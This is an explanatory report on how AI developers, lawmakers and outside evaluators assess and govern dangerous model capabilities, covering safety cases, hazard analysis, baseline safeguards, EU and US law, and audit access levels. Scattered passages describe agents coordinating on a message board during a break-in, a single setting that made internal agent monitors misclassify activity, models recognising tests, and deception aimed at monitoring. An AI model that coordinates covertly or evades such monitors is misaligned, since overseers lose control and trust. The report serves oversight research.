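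If the tests are weak, an author who wants to reach a particular conclusion may fill the gap with persuasive writing. The Frontier Model Forum lists flaws that reviewers commonly find in such arguments: treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, citing only favorable results, reasoning in circles, and assuming that attackers will overlook simple tricks.

A safety case can go wrong in this way even for an established technology. In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod already had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about thirty years, and so had missed serious dangers.

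### Hazards first

System-safety engineers begin with the harm they want to prevent and ask how it could happen. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of nuclear power, where analysts combine fault trees with event trees. Fault trees trace an accident back to its possible causes, and event trees follow an initial fault forward to its possible results.

In STPA, a method that the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, analysts instead examine the actions that are supposed to keep a system safe. One such action in the chatbot is blocking a dangerous request. The filter may fail to block the request, or it may block a harmless one, such as a doctor's question about poisoning. It may also act too late, when half the recipe is already on the screen, or stop working partway through a long conversation. For each failure, the analysts then look for circumstances that could cause it. They ought to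 find causes such as a setting that turns the filter off for contractors, and they could do so without testing the model.

A hazard analysis can also help a company choose between safeguards when it does not know how dangerous its model is. Suppose one attacker in ten reaches the model by a route without a filter, and the filter misses 5 per cent of the dangerous requests that do pass through it. Let $q$ be the unknown chance that the model gives a usable answer when nothing blocks it. An attacker then succeeds with probability

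$$q\,(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05) = 0.145q$$

Sending everyone through the filter would lower this to $0.05q$, a cut of about two-thirds. Halving the filter's error rate would lower it only to $0.1225q$, a cut of 16 per cent. The company should therefore close the unfiltered route first, whatever $q$ is, but it still needs a rough estimate of $q$ to judge whether either improvement is worth the money.

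Evaluations can supply that estimate. One method that Ziosi and colleagues describe breaks an attack into steps, estimates how well attackers do at each step without AI, and uses benchmark results to estimate how much AI would change those figures. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyber risk. Testers choose each benchmark to inform the estimate for a particular step in a particular attack, so they have a better idea what a high score would mean.

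Once an analysis has found the risks, ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide for people who write safety standards, recommends safe design first, then guards, then warnings. A company that follows this order for dangerous biology has to decide what to leave out of the training data before it trains the model, when there is no model to evaluate yet. It can base that decision only on a forecast of what the model would otherwise learn and on tests of earlier models.

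The main limitation is that analysts can only examine hazards they have thought of. To anticipate the Hugging Face break-in, they would have had to imagine hundreds of agents setting up a message board and sharing tips on it. When nobody can estimate the probabilities, the analysis may also produce a very long list of hazards with no good way to rank them. A company following Guide 51's preference for safe design could then retrain a model at great expense because of a danger that may not exist.

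### Baseline safeguards first

A company can also give every advanced model a set of safeguards before it has any evaluation results. The clearest recent example is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that NIST wrote with America's National Security Agency and CISA, the country's civilian cybersecurity agency. The guidance is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It calls them "super intelligence" agents because a presidential order in September told American agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

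Much of the guidance covers what an organisation should do before an agent starts work. It should give the agent access only to what its task requires, limit its internet use to an approved list where possible, and send that traffic through a monitored gateway. It should also restrict communication between agents so that they cannot coordinate without permission, and be able to shut them down quickly. Staff should rehearse their response to an incident. If one happens, they should verify and strengthen the containment before restarting the agents.

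The guidance tells organisations to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes and weaknesses, and to base their security design on this assumption instead of a measurement. Evaluation is still necessary, but mostly to test the safeguards. Organisations should have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them, using AI only where a stray action could not damage critical systems. They should also check that their monitors work.

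The obvious objection is the cost of protecting models that don't need it. The earlier invented example gives a way to calculate this. Of 1,000 models, 100 were dangerous, and the test flagged 60 of those along with 90 safe ones. A company that puts safeguards only on the flagged models pays for 150 sets and leaves 40 dangerous models unprotected. Protecting all 1,000 takes another 850 sets, or about 21 for each extra dangerous model covered:

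$$\frac{850}{40} \approx 21$$

If a set of safeguards costs 5 million dollars, the company spends about 106 million to prevent 100 million in harm, so relying on the test is slightly better. If a set costs 1 million, the company spends 21 million to prevent the same harm, so it should protect every model. Cheap safeguards therefore belong in the baseline, and a threshold is useful for expensive ones.

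A baseline can also be too weak. The people who write it base it on their experience with earlier models, and if nobody measures the new model well, they may not notice that it needs stronger protections. A baseline also doesn't specify when a company should stop. The American guidance covers only some dangers. It defines a control incident as agents taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told them to take, so the definition excludes a model giving a user instructions for making a virus.

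### One uncertain model, five next steps

Suppose the chatbot company has trained a new model that is good at biology. It wants to offer the model through its own servers next month and publish the weights later. It still has the previous model's filter, which red-teamers have tested thoroughly.

The company tests the model in stages, following the pilot approach described in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Automated tests come first because they take only a few days. If the results are worrying, testers spend a week or two examining the model by hand. If doubts remain, experts run red-teaming or uplift studies, which can take several more weeks. The institute's staff advised against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

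The new model outscores human experts on seven of nine quick biology tests. Four biologists then question it and split two to two on whether it would significantly help a beginner make a weapon. In a small uplift study, 6 of 20 beginners complete a harmless laboratory task with the model's help, compared with 4 of 20 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about −17 to +37 points, so the study can't settle the disagreement.

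| Approach | What the company does next | What happens to the release |
|---|---|---|
| Governance first | Records that it could not measure the risk and refers the decision to the responsible executive | Depends on the company's risk tolerance and on the executive |
| Thresholds first | Checks whether its framework requires it to rule the danger in or out | The filter goes on if the danger has to be ruled out, but perhaps not otherwise |
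| Argument first | Abandons the claim that the model cannot help a beginner and builds its case on the filter and security | The servers can go ahead if the argument holds, but there is no case for publishing the weights |
| Hazards first | Traces how a beginner could get from the model to a weapon, and considers retraining without hazardous biology | Possibly a delay, and no published weights until the design is safer |
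| Baseline safeguards first | Keeps the filter, monitoring and security that every model gets, and asks whether they are strong enough | The servers can go ahead on time, but publishing the weights would remove most of the baseline |

Any of these approaches could lead a sensible company to much the same decision, largely because it has a good filter ready. It would release the model behind the filter and keep the weights private for now.

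Without the filter, the approaches lead to different decisions. A company that requires baseline safeguards cannot release the model until it has built one. A safety case fails because the company cannot show that the model is harmless or that anything would prevent the harm. A hazard analysis would point towards retraining or a much more restricted release. Under the other two approaches, the model might still be released without safeguards, if the executive is willing to accept a high risk or the framework requires proof that the model is over the threshold before it requires safeguards.

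The approaches divide differently when a test result is misleading. Suppose the testers used a poor harness and the dangerous model scored low on all nine tests. The company would have no doubts to resolve. A frontier safety framework would not require the filter, the executive would see reassuring figures, and a safety case might well cite the scores as proof that the model cannot help anyone make a weapon. The baseline filter would still be running, and the training data would still lack any hazardous biology that the company had removed because of a hazard analysis.

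### The order in European law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as a biological attack. The voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls the Code the default way to show compliance.

Under the Code, signatories decide whether risks are acceptable after analysing them and before releasing the model. According to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they specify criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether the model meets them and, on that basis, decide whether to proceed with developing, selling or using it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the criteria as clear, measurable thresholds for each risk a company has identified. Signatories must also keep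 suitable safety and security measures in place throughout the model's life, so the process is more like a cycle than a fixed sequence.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* says that signatories will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods and measures, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out systemic risk. The chatbot company's quick biology tests did not conclusively rule it out, so the company could not stop at those tests, and the uncertainty would be a reason for stronger measures.

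Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin has to allow for changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk, in the assessment and in the safeguards. For example, the model may improve after the assessment, testers may have failed to elicit its full ability, and users may find a way round the filter. In the earlier example, the filtered chemistry chatbot was expected to cause one injury a year, against a limit of two. If each of these three uncertainties could raise the figure by half, the estimate becomes

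$$1 \times 1.5^3 \approx 3.4$$

and the risk is no longer acceptable. The Code doesn't fix the size of the margin, so a company could choose 1.1 instead of 1.5, get 1.3 injuries and go ahead. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often had no such margin at all.

These obligations have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when enforcement could begin. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains that since then the European Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has said that for companies that sign the Code, it will concentrate on whether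 they are following it. The EU has since postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, which are separate from those on general-purpose models, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### The order in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a frontier safety framework, and the two laws describe its contents in the same words, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

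New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a section of the RAISE Act, mostly puts thresholds first. A developer must describe how it defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it assesses whether a model has them, and how it applies safeguards "based on the results". It must also explain how it reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Some other required topics, such as security for the weights of unreleased models, the response to safety incidents, and internal governance, do not depend on a test result.

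New York's law does not specify where a threshold should be, how good a test has to be, or what a developer should do when the results are unclear. The developer decides these things in its own framework, which it must then follow by law. If the framework requires safeguards unless the developer can rule a danger out, leaving them off in a doubtful case would break the law, but a developer whose framework requires them only when the danger is established could leave them off. A developer may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to the text on the New York State Senate site, the legislature's stated intent was that developers should take care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the section on frameworks does not specify how to measure that proportion.

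The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this kind of law, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is fair, given how quickly tests become saturated. But such a law leaves the most important choice to companies that have a financial reason to choose the weaker rule.

New York does require one step to come first. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. According to IRMI, the law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that large developers are those with annual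 revenue above $500 million. The portal opened on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, far below the European maximum. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law a week after the portal opened. Illinois has passed a broadly similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

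### How organisations mix the approaches

In practice, organisations combine several of these approaches. OpenAI sets capability thresholds, but since the Hugging Face incident it has also required monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in a test, whatever earlier tests found. Google DeepMind's framework makes some use of safety cases. NIST wrote a framework that starts with governance and has since helped write guidance that puts technical safeguards before testing.

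METR (2025) has drafted a template framework based on the EU Code. It calls for scientific standards in testing, open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour, safety margins, adequate resources, a healthy risk culture and readiness for serious incidents. A company that followed it would use at least three of the five approaches.

The right mixture depends partly on how much the organisation knows about how its system will be used. The OCC (2026), which supervises American national banks, has published a 16-component framework for examining how banks use AI. It starts with the system's purpose and permitted uses, then classifies the risk, and puts testing thirteenth. This order makes sense for a tool that checks payments for fraud, because the bank knows what the tool will do and can limit it to that. The developer of a general-purpose model has much less of this information before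 testing.

Mixing approaches protects a company from a bad test only if some of its controls don't depend on the test. For example, a company might call its biology filter a baseline safeguard but exempt any model that scores below a threshold on the test. If the test underestimates a dangerous model, the company won't apply the filter that was meant to protect people from such a mistake.

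## Can outside evaluators make the evidence more trustworthy?

Developers ran most of the tests described in the previous sections on their own models. They also chose the tests, decided which results to publish and stood to gain from reassuring ones. An outside evaluator has less at stake, but may have only the same poor tests to use.

### What outsiders can and cannot fix

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how developers use outside evaluators. Some confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests or checking its reasoning. Others test the model with their own methods or supply expertise the developer lacks.

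A second test is worth much more if it is a different test. In the earlier invented example, a pass lowered the chance that a model was dangerous from 10 per cent to 4.7 per cent. Suppose an outsider reruns the same test and the model passes again. If the test's errors come from badly chosen questions, they will recur whoever asks the questions, and the chance of danger stays at 4.7 per cent. If the outsider uses a different test that is equally accurate and makes unrelated errors, a pass multiplies the odds of danger by 4/9 a second time:

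$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{4}{9} \times \frac{4}{9} \approx \frac{1}{46}$$

The chance is about 2.1 per cent. Rerunning a test still helps find mistakes in how the developer ran or scored it, which the Forum reports is common.

Outsiders can do a great deal about selective reporting. Suppose the developer in the example tests its model three times, with a superficial change each time, and reports only the pass at the end. A reader who sees one pass puts the chance of danger at 4.7 per cent. An evaluator with access to the records also sees two failures. Dangerous models fail 60 per cent of the time and safe ones 10 per cent, so each failure multiplies the odds by six:

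$$\frac{1}{9} \times 6 \times 6 \times \frac{4}{9} \approx 1.8$$

If the test's errors are independent, the chance of danger is then about 64 per cent, which the evaluator could find out without running a test.

Using an outside evaluator does not improve a test that measures the wrong thing. A chemistry exam that cannot show whether a chatbot would help a beginner make a poison still cannot show this when a university runs it. Outside evaluators can also fail to elicit a model's full ability or be fooled by cheating, according to OpenAI's playbook for them.

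### From querying a model to reading company records

The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information about the model | Suggested use |
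|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | Models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also inspect all of the model's internal workings and retrain it | Comprehensive | Very large jumps in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

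An evaluator with black-box access can show that a model is able to produce a working recipe by getting one from it, but a failed attempt shows only that those requests didn't work. The failure is more informative if the company also provides a version of the model that doesn't refuse and lets the evaluator read the model's reasoning, which helps to distinguish a refusal from a lack of knowledge.

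Grey-box access helps evaluators measure how likely rare answers are. If a chatbot gives a particular recipe once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only read its answers may have to ask thousands of times before seeing it. An evaluator with grey-box access can see the probabilities and calculate the chance of that exact answer. The calculation doesn't show how often the chatbot gives some version of the recipe, because it could word the recipe in many ways.

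White-box access lets evaluators retrain a model to find out whether an ability is missing or hidden. It also lets them look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness makes this access necessary. The argument is sound, but researchers must also be able to interpret what they find inside the model.

More time also lets outside evaluators write new tests, fix faulty ones and rerun those that gave surprising results. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They consider more than 20 working days a long evaluation.

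None of these levels lets an evaluator see how a company uses its own models. To make that possible, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators much the same access as employees, usually in the company's offices. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. METR found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's software misclassify the agents' activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. An evaluator with access only to the model would have had little chance of finding this.

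METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want these evaluators to work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and take serious concerns to the company's board.

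### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how much it could have missed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. They do not indicate how safe the company is, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they would miss | Rough cost |
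|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks, with black-box access and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and basic failures in safeguards | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months, with grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and practices that differ from company policy | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
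| AAL-3 (high) | Several years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

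Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. When they published the proposal in January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They suggested 2027 for the upper two levels, but only if investment began soon, and they described both that date and the cost estimates as very uncertain.

The levels are meant to prevent "abstraction errors," in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company but readers wrongly apply the finding to the whole. A company may use riskier models internally than the one it shows the auditor, or change a filter's settings after the audit. Its public website may be secure while its model weights are poorly protected.

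Anthropic's tests, for example, correctly showed that its bioweapon filters were hard to beat, but millions of contractors' conversations did not pass through them. An AAL-1 audit of the public product would probably have missed this gap. An AAL-2 audit would have found it only if the auditors had looked in the right place. If a company has 50 routes into its models and one has no filter, auditors who check ten routes at random have a 20 per cent chance of finding the unfiltered one.

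Even an AAL-4 audit would not fix an invalid test. It could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company ran exactly the chemistry exam it described, on the right model, and reported every result, even if the exam was a poor measure of the risk. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own tests and measures, which would help if better ones exist.

### Who pays the evaluators?

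Outside evaluations are still a minority of those developers publish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and, where possible, to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. The rest of the funding came largely from a small group of charities, companies and governments, and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

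These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, and the count gives a quick automated test the same weight as a month of expert red-teaming. Shared funding doesn't prove bias, but evaluators with the same backers may have similar ideas about which dangers matter, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

*FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes second-party evaluators, who work under contract to the developer, from third-party evaluators, who are independent. By that definition, many evaluators that companies call third parties are second parties. Developers have also promised little outside evaluation. OpenAI promises in its framework to work with outsiders "when available and feasible" if it decides a release warrants deeper testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI 25 per cent for having third parties replicate its evaluations.

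The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, has proposed stricter terms in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories. The letter calls for evaluators who have no other significant business with the companies they examine and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Under its terms, evaluators would control what they publish, apart from limited redactions, and have funding that continues even if they criticise the company. The Forum also recommends that each company host several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public.

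In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the Forum's own members are independent. He points to their overlapping boards, funding from charities linked to effective altruism, and staff who used to work for AI companies. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

The Forum also has a written standard, AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists gaps in it. Bak-Coleman says that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors may own undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, a man evaluates his sister's AI company while she is offering him a job at four times his salary.

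Bak-Coleman is scathing about the whole field, but the ties he describes between evaluators and developers are partly unavoidable, since most people who understand frontier models have worked with the companies that build them. METR's harsh review of Anthropic's staff survey shows that an evaluator with such ties can still be critical. Bak-Coleman's best point is that an evaluator who needs a company's permission to examine its next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently, even without taking any money. Disclosure rules do little about this conflict because it is already obvious, so a legal right of access would do more.

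### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the most systematic attempt to find out. Casper, Singh and two colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of the findings, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

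They then searched for public evidence that the company had responded in a specific and proportionate way, for example by changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to attribute the change explicitly to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent. Policymakers did little better, taking up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

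Companies may have acted on some of the 86 per cent of findings that the study counted as having no response. They might have fixed a weakness quietly, or without crediting the people who found it. Some findings may also have concerned models that were about to be replaced. The study still shows that the public usually can't tell whether a company has acted, which is a serious problem if outside tests are supposed to reassure people.

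*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a procedure to address this. The company would document what it changed and why, and submit this record to the evaluator and to a body that oversees evaluators. The evaluator would then retest the system and check whether the fix had caused new faults. The company and the oversight body would get the full report, while a business using the model would learn only how the model performed in that business's setting.

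### Why developers limit access

Developers have some good reasons for restricting access. An evaluator who can see a model's output probabilities may work out details of its design. One who can retrain the model and study its filters will learn how to defeat them, and could misuse that knowledge or have it stolen. Evaluators who work for several developers may also accidentally pass ideas from one to another.

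The Frontier Model Forum adds that full replication takes a lot of time and computing power, and can be impossible without revealing trade secrets. It also finds that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely. Developers have a stake in this, but the independent researchers who propose deeper access accept most of these points.

Other industries handle secrets that are just as sensitive. During a merger, companies share confidential information in "clean rooms", where nobody can remove material and the system records who looks at what. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. AI developers could give evaluators company laptops, limit them to the systems relevant to their work and impose a similar waiting period. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer than remote testing,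 which often means sending login credentials over the internet. Engineers are developing secure hardware that would let an evaluator test a model without seeing it, but Brundage and colleagues report that engineers had tried it only on small systems not in real use.

Developers also worry about embarrassment and lawsuits. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report, and the same could happen to an AI evaluator's notes. Charnock, Williams and colleagues reply that developers mostly have to accept this risk, because finding problems is the purpose of an assessment. But they also mention ways to reduce it, including exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. Such clauses would bring back the selective reporting that outside evaluation is supposed to prevent. If ten companies host evaluators, three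 of the reviews find serious problems, and two of those three companies withdraw, the public sees eight reports, of which only one describes serious problems.

### Should evaluators verify claims or produce evidence?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify what companies claim about safety and security, and to check their practices against common standards. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokers. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies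 have discussed creating their own standards body*).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted government involvement in their planned standards body, but later reportedly decided to proceed without it (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They aim to launch the body in late 2026 or early 2027, according to 金融界's Chinese-language report *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The body would turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific standards, set qualifications for auditors and write rules for reporting incidents. In late September, its planners were still discussing whether it should test models itself.

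A body that the three companies create and run would not resolve conflicts of interest, but it could be useful for routine matters, such as a common format for incident reports. Its standards would be more credible if someone else decided whether a company had met them.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Three bills before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before each release. Another, the FRONTIER Act, already included independent audits when its sponsors introduced it in July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In Illinois, SB 315 will require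 large developers to pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. A company with a vague framework could pass that audit without being safe.

Cotra disagrees with this emphasis on verification because she considers companies' claims about losing control of AI too vague and incomplete to audit yet. She thinks auditing is a valuable goal for outsiders, but for now she would rather they work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the danger, looking for evidence in many ways and publishing as much of it as possible.

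Cotra gives three reasons for publishing. First, companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details with competitors in private, so they learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents. Second, scientists outside the industry could join the discussion, and they have much less to gain from faster progress than company employees do. Third, readers could judge whether the evaluators had done good work. METR described its methods in its report on the Hugging Face break-in but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra presents this as a compromise, made because time was limited and trade secrets had to be protected.

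The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because only some claims are ready to be audited. An auditor could check a claim as precise as "Every outside conversation passes through the filter," but not "The risk from misalignment is low," because nobody has agreed on what evidence would show the second claim to be false. Auditing claims of that kind too early could do harm. A company that expects an audit has a reason to make vague claims, which are easier to defend, and an auditor's approval would make them sound better established than they are.

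Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the related question of how to get useful results from the access that companies have promised. In the investigation at OpenAI, for example, METR and Redwood entered the building and received a huge number of records, but they couldn't answer some questions because they had only six days and no way to query the model. A company could truthfully announce that it had hosted evaluators even if they learned very little.

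Some critics think outside evaluation could make things worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that caution is warranted because experts warn of human extinction but disagree widely about how likely it is and how to make AI safe. It argues that evaluation organisations do harm by moving the burden of proof away from the companies. This criticism of the burden of proof is fair whenever a release goes ahead unless an evaluator finds something dangerous. It applies much less to a licensing law that requires approval before release, and outside evaluators could supply the evidence for that decision.

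### Which remedy fits which weakness?

Companies and lawmakers often propose outside evaluation as if it were a single remedy, but the problems it is supposed to solve need different measures:

| Weakness | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The developer gains from a reassuring result | An evaluator who does not depend on the developer for money, future work or permission |
| The developer publishes only favourable results | Access to complete records, and a right to publish that the developer cannot veto |
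| The developer's staff lack expertise | Several outside teams with different specialities |
| The evaluator sees only part of the company | Embedded assessments, and checks chosen by the evaluator |
| The company does not act on the findings | A deadline for a public response, a retest, and a regulator who can block a release |
| The company's claim is too vague to check | Published evidence and a more precise claim |
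| The test does not measure the danger | Research into a better test |

Most of these remedies depend on a law or a contract. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She also wants measurement standards, mandatory fixes and a clear division of responsibilities.

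Spending on better access and stricter independence would mostly be wasted on the last weakness. If the chatbot company pays $1 million for an AAL-2 audit of its chemistry exam, it will learn whether it ran the exam properly, but not whether the chatbot would help a beginner make a poison. The laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million and left a lot of uncertainty, but it did measure what people could do with a model's help.
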